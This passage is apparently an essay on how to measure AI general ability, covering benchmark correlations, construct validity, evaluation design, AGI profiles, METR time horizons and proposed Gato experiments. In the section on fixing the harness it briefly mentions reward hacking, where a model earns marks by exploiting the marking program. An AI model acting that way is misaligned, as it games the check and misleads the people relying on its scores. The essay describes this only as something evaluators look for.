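The strength of the factor also doesn't measure how able the models are. Ilić and Gignac note that *g* appears in people at all levels of ability, so weak models could have a strong common factor too. Krakauer instead argues that a single component should come to dominate as models approach AGI, and finds the opposite. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from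 only four, so the drop may not be real. Even if it is, it shows only that models have come to differ in more ways, and all of them could still be getting better at everything.

Nor does a strong factor allow precise predictions about one model. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average score was about 49%, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the average correlation was 0.73. A model that scores 69% on one test is one standard deviation above average. On another typical test we should expect it to score

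49 + 0.73 × 20 ≈ 64%

with a standard error of 20 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 14 points. The 95% range runs from about 37% to 90%. Averaging over many tests would help, but even with an unlimited number of them the standard error would be 20 × √(1 − 0.73), or about 10 points, because the rest of the variation is peculiar to the new test. This calculation also assumes that the new test is related to the old ones as closely as they are to each other.

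That assumption failed for GPT-6 Astra. It scored almost the same as its predecessor, Sol, on the Artificial Analysis index, but about eight times as high on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when both models used the same harness. If one ability governed both results, and the index measured it well, the two models should have scored about the same on the games. The index may have left out whatever Astra had become better at, but anyone who used it to predict the result on the games would have been badly wrong.

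### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Nobody can measure reasoning or intelligence directly, the way a researcher can measure the length of a table. We have to infer them from answers to questions, and the inference may be wrong. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

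A test that works for people may measure something else in machines. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four kinds of ability taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. They classed HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a test of reasoning about new problems. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 with those on an elementary mathematics test in the same class, but at 0.95 with those on WinoGrande, which they classed as a reading test. Their four-ability model did not fit the data, and they left open whether language models show intelligence or only achievement, meaning what they have learned from training.

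These correlations cast doubt on whether each test measures the ability it is named after. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out that when nearly all benchmarks agree, many of them are probably measuring the same thing. That supports treating the total as a measure of general ability, but it makes a high score on a legal benchmark, for example, weaker evidence that a model has good legal reasoning.

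*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to the word "general". It argues that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible AI, but that those benchmarks lack the construct validity to measure progress broadly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines this problem by reviewing 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, and offers benchmark designers a checklist.

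In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a broad concept, a precise definition of it, the test, and the resulting scores. They point out that AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the concept to the test. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived is an extreme case, because he used the concept without a definition or a test.

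Kearns describes Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) as among the researchers who want benchmark designers to justify the connection between a score and the ability they claim to measure. How much justification they need depends on the claim. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, rather than of the test itself. A coding benchmark can be good evidence that one model writes better code than another but very poor evidence that either is an AGI. If people use benchmarks only to compare models on similar work, *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in calling many of them "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity.

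### Predicting results on unseen tasks

The decisive check is whether a model's scores predict how well it will do on tasks that weren't used to calculate them. If the scores reflect a general ability, the predictions should be good even when the new tasks look quite different. They should get worse as the tasks become less familiar if the scores only reflect practice on particular kinds of question.

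Kearns ran a mild version of this check on 19 parts of a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Kearns left out one part at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the omitted part. Kearns then used that relationship to predict how the strongest 20% had done on the omitted part.

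| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error (transformed scores) |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.47 |
| Kearns's factor model, which includes size | 1.16 |

Both methods that used the other scores predicted better than size alone on all 19 parts, further evidence that the common factor is more than a stand-in for size. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The check was fairly easy to pass because all the parts are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, and because the methods could learn from most of the models' results on the part being predicted.

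Ruan and colleagues went further, using simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to predict how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Working only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's performance accurately. This is impressive, but they also needed the weaker models' scores on the agent tests, and such scores don't exist for a kind of task that no model has tried yet.

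Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may make models look less general than they are.

### Rating what each task demands

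*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method that rates questions on 18 scales, each with its own rubric, and doesn't depend on comparisons with other models. *Scales++* (2025), which borrows the method, lists scales for logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale, depending on how much of that ability the question requires.

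The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each of the 18 scales, and estimate an ability from each curve. They also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

Suppose a model can usually answer questions up to level 2 in spatial reasoning and level 4 in scientific knowledge. It should be able to answer a new question rated 1 in spatial reasoning and 4 in scientific knowledge, but probably not one with those ratings reversed. The total number of tasks it has passed would give the same prediction for both. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the assessor predicts results well even on new tasks and benchmarks, a kind of evidence that a count alone doesn't provide.

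The method still depends on people having thought of the right scales. If a model fails for a reason that none of the 18 covers, such as forgetting its plan after every move, the ratings won't reveal that reason. The ratings also come from a language model, which may misjudge what an unfamiliar task requires.

### Prediction evaluations

Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI has proposed testing the people who make claims about models, as well as the models. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes a way for regulators to do this, called a prediction evaluation. A developer first submits a model and its test results. The regulator prepares further tests and describes them to the developer, who must predict, without running them, whether the model will pass each one. The regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

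Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions about whether a model will pass a test as a sign that its developer understands it poorly, but the right comparison depends on how often the model passes. If it passes 80 tests out of 100, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time without understanding anything. Chan also suggests a better standard, the accuracy of people who know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

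The same procedure would work for a claim based on a task count. Suppose a company reports that its model matches experts on 85% of tasks in 44 occupations, then predicts a rate of 80% for ten new occupations before testing the model on them. If the rate is 78%, the original count was useful for predicting performance outside the 44 occupations. The company was wrong to think so if the rate is 35%, even if it ran the original test carefully.

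Chan concedes that running more tests might be more useful than asking anyone to predict the results. There may also be nobody who can predict them well, but that would be worth knowing too, because anyone who calls a model generally capable is predicting how it will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### When a count is a fair proxy

A count is a fair proxy for general ability when it is used to rank models of the same broad type that took varied tests under the same conditions. Language models' scores on different tests correlate strongly enough that a clear lead on a broad index probably means a lead on most similar work. A very small lead does not, and a specialised model can be the best choice for one job despite a low total. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this warning about its own index.

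Scores on many tasks become a poor proxy for general ability when a developer has trained heavily for those particular tests. Scores on different tests are usually correlated, but such training raises some without raising the others. An exam total is similarly a poor guide to the ability of a pupil who saw the questions in advance.

A count of tasks is also a poor proxy for general ability in a system unlike the ones in these studies. The studies cover language models, so they give no reason to think that success in one of Gato's mazes is correlated with success at other tasks. Gato's scores varied widely across groups of tasks.

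The claim that a system has reached AGI is about its level of ability, which even high correlations between models can't establish. To support such a claim, a count needs both a human baseline that shows how hard the tasks are for people and a record of correct predictions on kinds of task that weren't in the count.

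## Designing and reporting a better evaluation

Few published counts come with both a human baseline and a record of correct predictions, partly because a developer has to plan for these before running the test. Suppose a company wants to claim that its model does self-contained computer work as well as experienced professionals in most occupations. The steps below, listed in the order testers would take them, turn this into a claim that a test could show to be false.

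### Saying what would refute the claim

The testers start by deciding what "most" and "as well as" mean. They might require the model to match professionals in at least 60% of occupations, and count an occupation only if graders prefer the model's work at least as often as the professional's. To account for uncertainty, they treat the claim as supported if the whole 95% interval lies above 60%, refuted if it lies entirely below 60%, and undecided otherwise.

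This step takes almost no extra work, and it prevents the company from picking a flattering threshold later and announcing an undecided result as a success.

Next, the testers list the occupations the claim covers. They need to do this before seeing any results, or they may decide that the occupations where the model did badly were never really computer work. Aguilera Briones credits *A Definition of AGI* with doing this well. The paper took its ten domains from an existing psychological theory, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one without openly revising the definition. The drawback is that the testers must keep occupations whose work is awkward to obtain or mark.

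They then draw a sample. They might pick 50 occupations at random from a list of 400, ask professionals in each to list the jobs they did last month, and pick ten of those jobs at random. Random selection brings in dull and messy work that no one would have volunteered as a test question. This method is expensive because someone has to get clients' permission, remove personal data and find a way to mark each job.

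With 50 occupations, the model would have to keep up in at least 37 to support the claim, and in 23 or fewer to refute it. Anything from 24 to 36 would leave the claim undecided. The true undecided range is wider, since ten tasks can't show with certainty whether the model keeps up in an occupation. Testing 100 occupations would cut the margin of error from about 14 points to 10, at roughly twice the cost.

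### Sealing part of the test

The testers should set aside some of the occupations, perhaps 15 of the 50, and keep every task in them secret until the end. This is better than holding back a few tasks from each occupation, because a model that has practised on hundreds of accounting tasks may well manage a new one, and its success would be little evidence of how it would do in an occupation its developer had neglected. If the company also predicts the results on the secret tasks in advance, the testers can check how well the company understands the model.

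Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit the tasks and the results. They also propose varying the tasks' format, because quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for people and machines.

If the testers keep the tasks sealed, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and the testers need AI providers that won't keep a copy. Once the testers publish the tasks, critics can examine them, but somebody must write new ones for the next model. A sealed set of 15 occupations also has a margin of error of about 25 points, so it could detect a large drop in performance but not a modest one.

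### Testing people under the same conditions

To say that the model works "as well as" professionals, the testers need professionals to do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, time and tools. This is probably the most expensive step. If three people each spend seven hours on each of 500 tasks, they work 10,500 hours. At $80 an hour, that costs $840,000, not including marking.

Giving the professionals a random fifth of the tasks would cut the cost to $168,000 and still allow a comparison, though a less precise one. People's attempts also help to find faulty tasks. If three competent accountants all fail the same accounting task, it is worth checking for errors.

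Giving both sides the same tools doesn't guarantee that a test measures the intended ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of testing memory for historical events while allowing internet searches, which would measure the ability to search. The testers should let both sides search when testing the invented claim about work, because professionals do, but neither side should search when the claim is about memory.

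### Fixing the harness and repeating the runs

The testers also have to choose a harness and then stop adjusting it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this by trying harnesses on a small development set of tasks and then running the model on a separate, larger test set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. The staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets marks by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the task.

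Burnell and colleagues think it best to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and developers often don't disclose how the parts work. They concede that, oddly, the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Running the test again with a plain harness doubles the computing bill but shows how much the harness contributed.

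How many times should the model attempt each task? METR uses six runs. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume that the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, we can work out what repeated runs add. For n tasks with k runs each,

variance of the average = (B + W/k) ÷ n

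where B is the variance between tasks in the true success rate, here 1/6, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task, here 1/12.

| Design | Total runs | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 200 tasks, six runs each | 1,200 | 5.9 points |
| 1,200 tasks, one run each | 1,200 | 2.8 points |

Using six times as many tasks cuts the average score's margin of error by more than half, but running the same tasks six times as often barely reduces it. However, new tasks need authors, human attempts and marking, whereas a repeated run takes only computing time. Repeated runs are also the only way to tell a task the model can never do from one it does about half the time, which matters to anyone who relies on the model.

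### Publishing the results

Finally, the testers publish the model's and people's scores on every task, along with the costs, the settings and an uncertainty interval for each summary figure. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and chance variation in the model's output. Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance variation.

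Publishing every task in full would spoil the test for later models. A reasonable compromise is to publish all the scores, a short description of each task, and the full text of a random selection of tasks.

### Ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*

Reporting a test's results as a single count loses information, even if the test is well run. An obvious alternative is a profile, with a separate score for each ability.

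Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human mental tests. Each domain is worth up to 10 points. The framework specifies tasks instead of providing a dataset, and anyone can check a system's performance on them by hand or with the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to train for, though two careful testers could give the same system different scores.

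| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual domain scores are more informative than the total. The total rose 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in 29 months, but three of the ten domains didn't improve at all. At that pace, a model would reach 100 in early 2029 only if those three domains started to improve.

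Equal weights are also a choice, and different weights could change GPT-5's score without any change in the model. Three of the domains concern memory. If we averaged those three into one domain and weighted the resulting eight equally, the score would rise from 57% to 65%. If we instead doubled the weight on storing long-term memories, it would fall to 52%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it could not retain anything new between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises using a simple average and proposes a score based on coherence across the domains.

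One common way to penalise gaps is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero then makes the whole score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, even though GPT-5 is plainly more capable, so this method creates a worse problem than the one it solves.

The weights matter less than these objections suggest, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the AGI label for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain whatever the weights are. Changing the weights affects only the estimate of how close a system is to AGI. A score of 57% is a poor estimate of that anyway, because nothing in the method implies that the remaining 43 points will be as easy to gain as the first 57.

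The profile avoids one fault of task counts, since a thousand extra mathematics questions can't raise the mathematics score above 10. But it doesn't solve the problem of familiar tasks. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition requires coverage of many domains but not transfer to new conditions, so a developer could in principle prepare a model for each domain separately.

### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

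Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The framework also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

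Unlike *A Definition of AGI*, the framework includes motor control, which it classes under generation. The two frameworks therefore differ on whether a robot's clumsiness is evidence about its intelligence.

A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people in a large sample that it outperforms. This is much easier to interpret than a raw mark, because outperforming 70% of adults has a clear meaning. Burnell and colleagues would treat any faculty below the human median as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile over the best human score because it is difficult to estimate an uncertainty interval for a maximum.

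Most adults would probably fail a test that required them to be above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, roughly what psychologists find between mental tests, and follow a normal distribution, only 1 adult in 11 would pass. A system that fails may therefore still be as capable as a typical person, so a developer who wants to claim "typical human ability" should compare the system's whole profile with individual people's profiles.

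The larger problem is that many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other abilities are public. The three profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a Kaggle contest to build the missing tests.

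Each faculty score will still come from adding up task results, so someone will have to choose and weight the tasks. But a failure in one faculty will stay visible instead of being hidden in a total. Burnell and colleagues accept that profiles can't replace tests of the work a system will do, because researchers don't yet know how much a weakness in, say, attention affects performance in a given job.

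### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Both profiles record what a system can do when the test begins. Chollet's 2019 measure is about how much it needed in order to get there. In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training situations don't already supply. Priors are the useful information built into the system before it starts, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Chollet expresses these quantities as fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution.

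Suppose two systems reach the same skill, worth 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. A task count would give each system one pass. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

This definition addresses the weakness that made Gato's 450 tasks such poor evidence, because it gives little credit for skill that a developer has produced with training data. But like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, so no one can calculate an exact score. It also leaves the range of tasks and the value of each one to whoever applies it.

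ARC-AGI-3 puts part of the idea into practice by counting moves in unfamiliar games. The number of moves measures how much experience a player gains inside a game, but not what the player brought to it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on most levels, after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also bring a lot, including years of handling objects and whatever evolution supplied. Since the test doesn't measure what either brought, Astra's score supports a claim about how quickly it learns now, but doesn't show how efficiently it acquired that ability.

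### METR's time horizons

The number of tasks a model completes depends heavily on how difficult they are, so METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

For most tasks, METR pays people with relevant expertise to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the others, it uses experts' estimates or completion times from its quality checks. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

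OpenAI's success rates for its research agents, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, can illustrate the calculation. The logarithm of the odds of success is ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) = −0.16 for the shorter tasks and ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62 for the longer ones. If we place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, each doubling in length lowers this logarithm by 0.46. Extending the same line to shorter tasks gives a success rate of 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is rough because it lies far outside the data, but it shows how much the estimated task length depends on the required success rate.

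When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Crediting The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes about 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months, which matches the reported pace.

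The horizon is an improvement on a count. Adding a hundred easy tasks to a benchmark raises the pass rate but should hardly move the horizon, because the curve already predicts success on them. The horizon is also in units a manager can understand.

However, those units are less regular than they look. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly became more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't imply a steady improvement in ability, because going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

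Long tasks are the main practical difficulty. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes another METR researcher, David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

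Analysis choices also matter more when a model solves nearly every task in the set. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR later warned that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but any human times that were estimated rather than measured for week-long tasks remain uncertain.

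### Critics of the time horizon

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software work. Both points are correct. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. At that level, a few broken tasks could determine the result.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects to the small, biased sample of people and to the artificial tasks, which software can mark, which involve no colleagues, and in which mistakes seldom have consequences. METR acknowledges most of this. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The horizon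 is therefore a weak guide to AI's effect on employment, but a model that goes from 50-minute software tasks to week-long ones has clearly become much better at something useful.

The most concrete challenge comes from figures on work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. The corresponding estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long.

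Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from contractors who don't know the project. An expert who does might finish up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. The charts Naam calls wrong can still be right about the well-specified tasks they cover, but it is a mistake to use them to predict how long a model can work unsupervised in an office.

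For its November update, METR tested models on some of the missing kind of work. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change. Two kinds of task are too few to establish a general weakness in judgement, but they do show that a time horizon of a week doesn't apply to everything a researcher does in a week.

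### The experiments proposed for Gato

Profiles and horizons describe how well a system performs. To find out whether its training gave it an ability it can use elsewhere, researchers can change the training and observe the effect. In May 2022 a forum post, *Gato's Generalisation*, proposed several such experiments.

The post is openly sceptical. Its author suspected that Gato recognised which task it was facing and then switched to a largely separate skill. On this view, earlier training helped Gato with new tasks mainly because it had learned to process images and other inputs well, not because it had learned to plan.

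| Experiment | If Gato had a general ability | If Gato had mostly separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out many more tasks, including several Atari games | earlier training would speed up learning on most of them | it would help only where the training included close relatives |
| Try tasks unlike anything in the training data | Gato would learn them faster than an untrained network | it would have little or no advantage |
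| Remove all images from the earlier training | much of the head start would survive | the head start on visual tasks would mostly disappear |

The author wrote that meaningful success on the unfamiliar tasks would substantially change their mind. This experiment is the most valuable because the two explanations predict such different results. It also needs the larger set of held-out tasks, because DeepMind held out only one Atari game, and Gato could have done poorly on it just because that game is unusual.

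Another proposal was to train a very simple program to name the current task from the activity in Gato's early layers. If the program succeeded easily, Gato would at least have the information it needed to switch between skills. But this wouldn't show that Gato kept the skills separate. A person can tell chess from draughts at a glance and still use the same powers of concentration for both. To test for separate skills, researchers would have to alter the part of the activity that identifies the task and see whether Gato started playing the wrong game.

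The post also suggested comparing Gato's size and computing needs with those of its teachers, which would measure efficiency rather than generality. DeepMind's early Atari networks had little more than a million parameters each. At that size, 596 separate networks would have about 600 million parameters, half as many as Gato. Many of Gato's other tasks may have needed larger networks, but this estimate makes it doubtful that combining the skills saved much space.

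One possible explanation for Gato's head start is that almost any training may leave a network's parameters in a better state for further learning, even if it teaches nothing relevant. The author could not think of an experiment that would clearly distinguish this effect from a general ability. Training a comparison network on scrambled recordings would be a partial check. If the scrambled data gave the same head start, there would be no reason to credit Gato with anything more.

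### A reporting table for one claim

Outsiders usually can't run such experiments, so they depend on what a developer reports. A short table makes gaps in that reporting easy to see. This one covers OpenAI's November 2026 claim that its agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The entry on failures draws on TechRadar's account.

| Item | Published | Not in OpenAI's summary |
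|---|---|---|
| Claim | 46% success in October, up from 23% in March | what result would have refuted it |
| Tasks | research tasks inside OpenAI, grouped by length | the number of tasks, and how researchers chose which ones to delegate |
| Baseline | an estimate of how long a person would need | people's own success rate, or a comparison of quality |
| Conditions | OpenAI's coding agents; the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices | the harness, and any limit on time or cost per task |
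| Spread | 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks; from 25% for writing serving code to 79% for monitoring training runs | a margin of error |
| Failures | weak research judgement, experiment planning and software quality; mistakes in work that looked finished | how often each occurred and how much it cost to fix |
| Held-out results | the tasks came from the company's own research, not a public benchmark | results on a sealed set, or predictions for new kinds of work |

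The strongest claim this evidence supports is: "OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it studied that would take a person two to four hours, with success rates from 25% to 79% across three kinds of work."

The sentence leaves out "expert-level" because an estimate of how long a person would take doesn't measure how good that person's work would have been. It uses "the research tasks it studied" rather than "research tasks" because researchers choose which tasks to delegate.
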